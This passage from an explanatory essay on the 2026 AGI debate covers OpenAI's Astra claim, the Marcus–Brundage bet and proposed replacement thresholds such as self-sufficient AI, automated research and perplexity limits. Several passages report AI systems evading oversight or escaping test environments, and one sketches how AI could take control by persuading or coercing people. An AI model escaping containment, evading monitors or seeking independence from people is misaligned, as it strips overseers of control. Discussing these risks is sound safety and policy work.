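Most of these results are neither passes nor failures. We can't tell whether a score of 72.6% for operating a computer is good enough for AGI without a pass mark, or at least a comparison with people. The first two rows also depend on assuming that Astra can do whatever earlier GPT models could. That is reasonable for conversation, but developers change a lot between versions, and a new model is sometimes worse at something than the old one.

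The society found evidence about several proposed components of general intelligence and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others. Most of OpenAI's published tests involved work on a computer, whereas the coffee test requires a body. The society also wrote that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and ARC Prize had declined to call Astra AGI. On this evidence, Huang had no good basis for announcing AGI outright, though denying it outright would also have required a definition.

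### Ten tasks and a bet

The society's list also includes ten tasks that Marcus had pointed to in his reply to Huang. They come from a December 2024 bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI than Marcus. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two agreed that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They described four tasks as things ordinary adults could do, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The table follows the order of their list.

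| Standard | Task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions |
| | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text |
| | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications |
| | Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
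| | Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description |
| The most proficient people | Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| | Write screenplays that could win an Oscar |
| | Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize |
| | Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Ten completely separate programs would not count, but developers may adapt a system to a task within limits the two men set at about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges decides whether each task is feasible, so Brundage doesn't lose just because nobody tried a task. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen,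 so that the bet would not depend on advances in robots.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. AI was probably closer to succeeding at some of them than this suggests. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, though the games in ARC-AGI-3 are much simpler than commercial ones. OpenAI had also used Astra to turn a major new proof into a form that a computer can check, but a later clarification of the bet requires a system to do this for 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

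Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The scoring supports this, because someone who could do all four ordinary tasks and both kinds of expert work would score six out of ten and fail. To pass, a system must also do at least two of the tasks at the limit of human ability. Success would therefore be impressive evidence of AGI, which is all that Marcus and Brundage claimed, but failure would not show that a system was below the level of a typical adult. Forrester also notes that Marcus helped write the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. A well-educated adult gets full marks on that definition, so a system could meet it long before it could win an Oscar.

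### A proof from another model

Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society treated the proof as evidence of what OpenAI was developing, but warned that Astra itself may not have abilities that are spread across several systems.

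Brockman had said both that AGI would date from about this time and that it might be about this model, Astra. The proof supports the first statement much more than the second. All it shows about Astra is that it can formalise difficult mathematics, and the internal model is better evidence than Astra that somebody created AGI at around this time.

One could also credit OpenAI as a whole with everything its models can do, but then a collection of narrow programs could qualify as AGI, as it could under Nilsson's employment test. A single product that sent each request to the right model would avoid this objection, and its users might not care how many models it used. In September, however, customers could use Astra but not the model that found the proof.

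Private models also make it harder to date AGI's arrival. People can check a proof without knowing anything about the system that produced it, but checking it doesn't reveal how many attempts the model needed or what else the model can do. If the internal model was the first AGI, then AGI arrived on some earlier day, when OpenAI finished training the model, and people outside the company had no way to notice.

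### Agreement on AGI, disagreement on the date

Agüera y Arcas agrees that AGI exists, but he doesn't think Astra had anything to do with it. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He suggests that predicting the next word is an unusual narrow task, because a system that masters it has to learn a lot about the world and can then attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. Language and reasoning are separable in humans, since people with brain damage can lose language and still play chess or compose music, but he thinks they are not cleanly separable in language models. The models can also call on other programs for tasks they do poorly.

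Other people who thought AGI had arrived gave quite different dates.

| Person | When AGI arrived |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | With the first large language models |
| Altman | At some unnoticed point before the end of 2025 |
| The academics in Nature | By early 2026 |
| Achiam | Possibly by August 2026 |
| Huang | Earlier in 2026, and again in September |
| Brockman | At about the time of Astra's release |

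People who accept that AGI exists disagree by several years about when it arrived. This is stronger evidence against the milestone idea than sceptics' doubts are, because it suggests that AGI arrived gradually.

The sceptics also used different standards. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a person and learn better from less reading. Bach's standard concerns how a system achieves its results, which Morris and colleagues deliberately excluded from their levels. It is closer to Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning.

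Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster. He thought it lacked a creative spark. A machine that can do only what an AI researcher can do could still match ordinary people, as AGI is supposed to. But Goertzel did not say that Astra could do everything he could, which a claim of human-level generality would require.

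Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is very likely right, but one such failure would rule out AGI only if the definition allows no gaps in ability. Walsh also doubted there would ever be a single test for something general. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, asked which humans a system must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. She did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement was stable enough to judge by. That is a good reason to avoid both a confident "yes" and a confident "no".

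Marcus accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance. He was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar games, such as by recording the position of a mechanism and the lengths of its parts in a compact notation. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed something of this kind. He thought the key question was how robust the ability was, and he expected Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Huxiu reports that after each task Astra discards the notation it invented, so it can't build on it in the next.

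Huxiu also argues that the dispute would have ended if AI had reached AGI, so the dispute shows that AGI has not arrived. This assumes that AGI is a milestone everybody would recognise. If "AGI" is vague, as "tall" is, people can disagree about borderline cases indefinitely. The dispute is good evidence that AGI has no obvious boundary, but not that Astra falls short of AGI.

### What the announcement changed

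Very little money depended directly on Brockman's words, since OpenAI and Microsoft had already dropped AGI from their payment terms. But OpenAI was preparing to go public at a possible valuation of $850 billion, according to Kagi News, so it had reason to want investors to see its product as historic. Another Huxiu article describes AGI announcements as a way to shape capital markets' expectations. The remark may have helped OpenAI with investors, but they learned of Astra's abilities at the same time, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

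No legal duty depended on the announcement either, because neither the American nor the European system for reviewing models used AGI as a criterion. The Next Web explains that an American executive order of June 2026 let developers give government agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before a broad release. Participation was formally voluntary, and the director of the National Security Agency used classified tests to decide which models the arrangement covered. Brockman said the government had looked at Astra and asked for no changes. The European Commission had gained the power to evaluate models on 2 August, but only once they were on the market, and only if their documentation was poor or its scientific panel raised an alert.

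OpenAI's precautions with Astra came before Brockman's AGI announcement and did not depend on it. In August the company slowed the model's release to run extra safety tests because it might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety rules. A model reaches that level when it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it, released the model first to a limited set of organisations, and blocked its most advanced hacking abilities. According to Axios, the company also admitted that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called this a serious decline.

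Public alarm grew that autumn, and Kagi News connects it with the AGI claim. But there were also reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped from test environments and entered outside systems. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) described growing concern about models losing control as the background to technology executives' meeting with President Trump on 29 September. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to coordinate a slowdown. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, the alarm at that point was over the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research.

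People's use of AI probably changed more, because of the model itself. Brockman told Stratechery that developers previously had to write a special connector before an AI could use a piece of software, and that many programs offered no way to attach one. Astra can operate a program through the screen, as a person does. Its ability to lay out a circuit board or fill in a draft tax return is just as useful to a customer who thinks AGI is decades away. Bauschard, who writes about education, similarly argues that an AI can undermine the assumptions behind homework and exams without satisfying every philosopher's definition of AGI.

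This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a declaration of AGI gives nobody a reason to change their plans. It is a fairly easy test of that view, though, because Brockman offered no definition and no independent body had confirmed his claim. A finding by outside examiners, based on tests they had chosen in advance, would be more useful to a government. The events fit less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger claim that no result from a laboratory should prompt action by itself, since OpenAI delayed Astra because of what it found in its own tests of hacking ability, before any customer had used the model.

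## 2026: proposals to replace AGI with narrower thresholds

The term AGI may no longer be worth keeping if people who think AGI has arrived disagree by several years about when it did. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2026 essay that people should stop talking about AGI and name the specific developments they expect. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who saw no level of ability as special, she thinks crossing some thresholds could change a great deal.

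### The cloud and the Bay Area

Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, AI programs each did one thing, such as filtering spam or recognising zip codes, and "AGI" was a useful term for something far more capable and general. No program was close to meeting any definition, so the differences between definitions hardly mattered. But AI's abilities developed unevenly, and the best systems now meet some people's definitions while falling well short of others'.

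Toner gives the example of three people who think they mean the same thing by "AGI". One means OpenAI's o3 with tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means AI that works exactly like a human brain. She thinks the term may have stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares the approach to AGI with driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. The direction is clear all the way, but as the car gets closer, it becomes harder to say whether it has arrived. A driver from New York can head west for days without knowing where the Bay Area begins. Forty miles from San Francisco, the passengers may start to argue about whether they are there yet, but that doesn't mean they took the wrong road.

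Both comparisons explain why the dispute over AGI grew as AI improved, but they give less support to defining AGI as a direction. Drivers heading to San Francisco and San Jose can take the same road across Nevada, but they have to separate near the end. Similarly, twenty years ago almost any increase in generality was progress towards AGI under every definition. Today a developer can work on office tasks, on learning from fewer examples or on controlling robots, and which of these is the shortest route to AGI depends on the definition.

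Toner thinks that "AGI" no longer points in even a rough direction. Irving's comparison favours the directional view more, because it makes confusion near the destination seem normal. The comparison works well as long as each new model improves on the last at nearly everything, as GPT-5 did on GPT-4. If developers start to trade one ability for another, people will disagree about which direction counts as progress, as well as whether AGI has arrived.

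### Four replacements

According to Toner, people mostly use "AGI" for one of two purposes. Some want to say that AI still has a long way to go. She suggests the term "superintelligence" for this, meaning AI far smarter than people in most or all ways, because such AI is still distant enough for a vague term to be useful. Others want to predict that life will be very different after a certain point. She advises them to name the development that would cause the change and explain why it would.

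| Possible milestone | Why it might change what happens next |
|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research and development | AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate |
| AI as adaptable as humans | People who lost their jobs might have no new ones to move to |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI would no longer need people and could dispense with them |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | People should treat it very differently |

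Some of these milestones are more specific than others. Researchers have no accepted test for consciousness, so the last one would be at least as hard to date as AGI. "As adaptable as humans" also leaves open which humans and how quickly they must adapt. But each row includes what is at stake, so borderline cases are easier to settle. Someone worried about jobs, for example, can check whether displaced workers are finding other work without deciding whether the AI reasons as a person does.

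"Superintelligence" may soon have the same problem as "AGI", with different people using the word for different thresholds. Altman would judge it by whether AI could run a country or a large company better than any person, while *From AGI to ASI* describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of people. An AI could be a better chief executive than any human and still be less capable than the company it runs.

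### When AI does all the AI research

Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that an AI can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. Skill at AI research could well be enough on its own, because a system that has it can help produce the other abilities.

Fully automating that research might matter much more than partly automating it. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, AI needs almost no time for the parts it can do, and people have to do the rest one step after another.

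| Share of the work AI does | Time the project takes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 days | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 days | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 day | 100 times |
| 100% | Almost none | No limit from human work |

Going from 90% to 99% automation removes only nine days of human work but makes the project ten times as fast. AI could therefore take over research one task at a time, with no sudden gain in ability, and most of the acceleration would still come near the end. In practice, other limits would take effect first, because experiments need time on expensive chips, and even a laboratory that had automated every human task would have to wait for results.

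Faster research would then produce better AI, which could make research faster again. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. In the next table, the first doubling of AI's research ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast.

| Work needed for each new doubling, compared with the last | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
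|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 4 months | 37 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 60 months |
| 3 times as much | 61 months | 158 months |

In the top row, the doublings keep getting closer together, and on paper AI's ability would become infinite after four years. In the bottom row, progress slows even though AI does all the research. Full automation is therefore a threshold at which explosive progress becomes possible but not guaranteed.

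*From AGI to ASI* calls growth like that in the top row hyperbolic and notes that natural limits usually slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, giving an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where those limits are for AI research. The report estimates that three trends multiply the effective computing power available to AI by about ten each year. Chips give 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computing. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten. If AI doubled the speed of research on algorithms alone, each year would bring two years of improvement in algorithms, so the factor of 3 would become 9 and the product would be about 34.

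The report also suggests that if progress keeps accelerating, a series of transformative changes across science and technology may be more likely than a single great change when human-level AGI appears. Even then, people could usefully watch for the point at which the acceleration no longer depends on them.

Pachocki strongly expects that the present speed of progress could continue until AI is improving itself, and OpenAI is directing its research towards this. But he does not think greatly accelerating the research is right for the field as a whole. His main concern is whether people will remain part of the process, and Narayanan has the same worry about a closed loop of self-improvement.

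### AI that no longer needs people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a different threshold in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She was responding to a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI. She disagreed, since the model could not even run a vending machine profitably, but she did not find the argument very interesting. She wanted a more concrete milestone that would reveal where people really disagree about the future.

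Her milestone is a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, and the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first, the AIs might fit more copies onto existing chips by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would need to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, build data centres and find new sources of power. They would also have to repair whatever wore out and prepare for dangers such as solar storms.

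No benchmark score could establish that an AI population is self-sufficient, because that depends on how people have deployed AI as well as on what it can do. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but if people still do that work and no suitable robots exist, the AI population isn't self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage. Including deployment is reasonable here because the danger comes from AI no longer depending on people, and an ability that nobody has put to use doesn't remove that dependence. This reason doesn't apply to most definitions of AGI.

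Cotra thinks chip makers and AI companies will race to automate AI production once AI can do every part of it, because automated production will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years, since the AI industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. This is plausible for chip design but less so for mines and power grids, whose industries are slower and much more heavily regulated. Cotra answers that AI companies could buy or build those parts of the supply chain themselves.

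The threshold is directly relevant to the risk of human extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. It is less useful for judging other kinds of takeover. AI might gain lasting control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, since it could persuade or force them to build what it needs. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. She would use the idea to look for earlier signs, such as an AI taking steps to depend less on people.

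In January, she forecast that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She suspected that many people who say AGI is already here would find this absurd. Asking about self-sufficiency is useful because two people who agree that AGI exists could still disagree sharply about whether AI will soon be able to do without humans.

Self-sufficiency also has borderline cases. Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research, many robots are at work and people still do some scattered jobs. Nobody will then be sure how hard those people would be to replace, and no one can test this by removing them.

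### How far the wording moves a forecast

Forecasters have to choose a definition before they can give a date. In an April 2026 RAND review, Sarma and colleagues concluded that AGI is "a family of related concepts" with different implications for strategy. They listed eight, ranging from doing most economically valuable work to causing an industrial revolution. Two of them, automating nearly all AI research and doing scientific research from hypothesis to experiment, are narrower thresholds of the kind Toner wants.

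The forecasting site Metaculus defines AGI as a list of tests. Its two well-known AGI questions each require a single system to pass every test.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Resolve ambiguous pronouns and do well on a school mathematics exam | Score highly on exam questions in dozens of subjects |
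| Other abilities | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car |

Language models can attempt everything in the first column and most of the second, but the model car task requires a robot. A forecaster who expects rapid progress in software and slow progress in robotics should therefore give the two questions quite different dates, although both describe a "general" system. Neither list includes running a business or doing original research.

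Sarma and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They point out that the site's criteria are less demanding than many common definitions. A forecasting question needs criteria that people can check, and those criteria cover less than the idea of AGI, so the forecast dates will tend to be earlier. Forecasts for questions worded differently are much later.

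| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, early 2026 | One system passes a fixed list of tests | 2033 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | A system does at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, and a panel agrees | 2050 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

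The forecasts span 83 years. Different groups made them at different times, so wording is not the only cause of the spread, but both dates from 2023 come from the same survey.

More exact wording doesn't remove all disagreement. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less. The experts all knew what the problems were, so they mostly disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Claude helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. People can still ask whether a joint proof counts, but that question is much narrower than whether AGI has arrived.

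Sarma and colleagues advise governments to choose observable events that would make them reconsider their plans. The two they suggest are AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both would be hard to observe. For most of 2026, METR's tests could not reliably measure such long tasks. The share of research that AI has automated depends on how one counts, because AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code but choose few of its experiments.

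### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic already uses the acceleration of AI research as a threshold in its safety policy, and either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet it. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

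METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance, but it can determine whether a company reports that it has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

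METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. They compared the recent pace of improvement on well-specified tasks with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

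| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be low because the analysis understated Anthropic's earlier results or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Its evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to messier work.

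METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace of progress has doubled, a simple calculation attributes 0.8 of the increase to AI, so AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. A twofold threshold would then be met if it counted every cause of the speed-up, but not if it counted only AI. The threshold is far narrower than AGI, but its exact wording could still determine whether it has been met.

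Other evidence has similar problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some colleagues disagreed. Even if Kwa is right, doubling each researcher's output may not double the rate of progress, because researchers share a limited supply of chips.

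Outsiders can't check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. An expectation can give an earlier warning than a measurement, which avoids the delay that Kokotajlo criticised in GDP, but it is harder for anyone else to test. Declaring AGI would have given OpenAI valuable rights under its old contract with Microsoft, whereas meeting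 a safety threshold mainly brings a company more scrutiny and duties, so outsiders should worry more about a late declaration than an early one.

A threshold at full automation would have given no warning at this stage. METR (2026) had made a related criticism in its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, saying that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

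### Limits based on predicting text

In November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each step up. The suggested measure was perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier.

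Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each new token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose it gave probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50% to the three tokens that actually came next. Multiplying these gives 0.0625, and the cube root is about 0.4, so the model typically gave the right token about a 40% chance. Perplexity is 1 divided by this figure, or about 2.5. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between about two and a half equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

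Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The loss in the example is 0.92. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of OpenAI's scores. The last two columns assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
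| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | About 50% |

These small differences add up over a long text. A model scoring 0.76 gives the correct 100-token passage about three million times the probability that a model scoring 0.91 does.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that training a better predictor is the main source of progress in AI, and that most other methods only make use of the intelligence it produces. Pachocki wanted companies to agree on a maximum score and not exceed it until they could understand and monitor AI's behaviour well enough. One example of sufficient monitoring would be a successor to reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, a current practice that is becoming less reliable.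 *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

The proposal sets thresholds on the scale of perplexity, which falls gradually, with no score that marks the arrival of AGI. Companies would agree on a threshold, but to choose a sensible one they need to know which abilities will appear at which score. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at the scores reached so far, and Pachocki admitted that he did not know what would appear in the next range.

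Perplexity also reflects little of the later training that teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so a limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of the progress between them.

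Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the score for each token. If a model scores 0.91 on a passage of 100 tokens, its total loss is 91. If the same passage is divided into 120 tokens and the total loss stays the same, the score falls to 0.76. That drop is as large as the whole gap between GPT-4 and the model that produced new mathematics, even though the model's ability hasn't changed. Companies could avoid this by using the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. Mowshowitz thinks the scores would be useful even without a common standard, because they would show how fast each company's own models were improving.

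Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as a limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push companies to do more of the later training that it doesn't measure. Loss is easier to game than a hard test, where a high score takes ability, because a company near the limit would want a bad score and any developer can make a model slightly worse at predicting a particular set of texts.

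Altman and Brockman said they wanted to limit AI's ability relative to people, which perplexity also doesn't measure. Language models were better than people at guessing the next token years before anyone called them superintelligent. A limit on how far AI exceeds human ability would need a second measure that compares AI with people. Kaplan and Pachocki agree more closely on the danger, since both want people to keep control over AI that improves itself, but they disagree about which number would show in time that this control was at risk.

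### Computing power and revenue

Lawmakers have mostly chosen measures that are easier to check than AGI. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses computing power and revenue, so neither law requires anyone to decide whether a system is AGI.

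Sarma and colleagues accept that governments can observe computing power more easily than ability, but call it a crude measure. The same amount of computing can produce very different models, companies can stay just below the threshold, and they often keep the figures secret. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. Some of the world's most capable models may therefore fall below California's threshold, although the law also counts computing used to modify a model later. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under the law if it had trained even one model above the threshold.

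A fixed computing threshold also becomes a weaker test each year. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third annually, as *From AGI to ASI* estimates, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years. A company could then build an equally capable model well below the legal threshold. A perplexity threshold would avoid this problem because it measures how well a model predicts text, regardless of the computing used to train it. A revenue threshold identifies companies that can afford to comply, but it could miss a small laboratory that has a very dangerous model and no customers.
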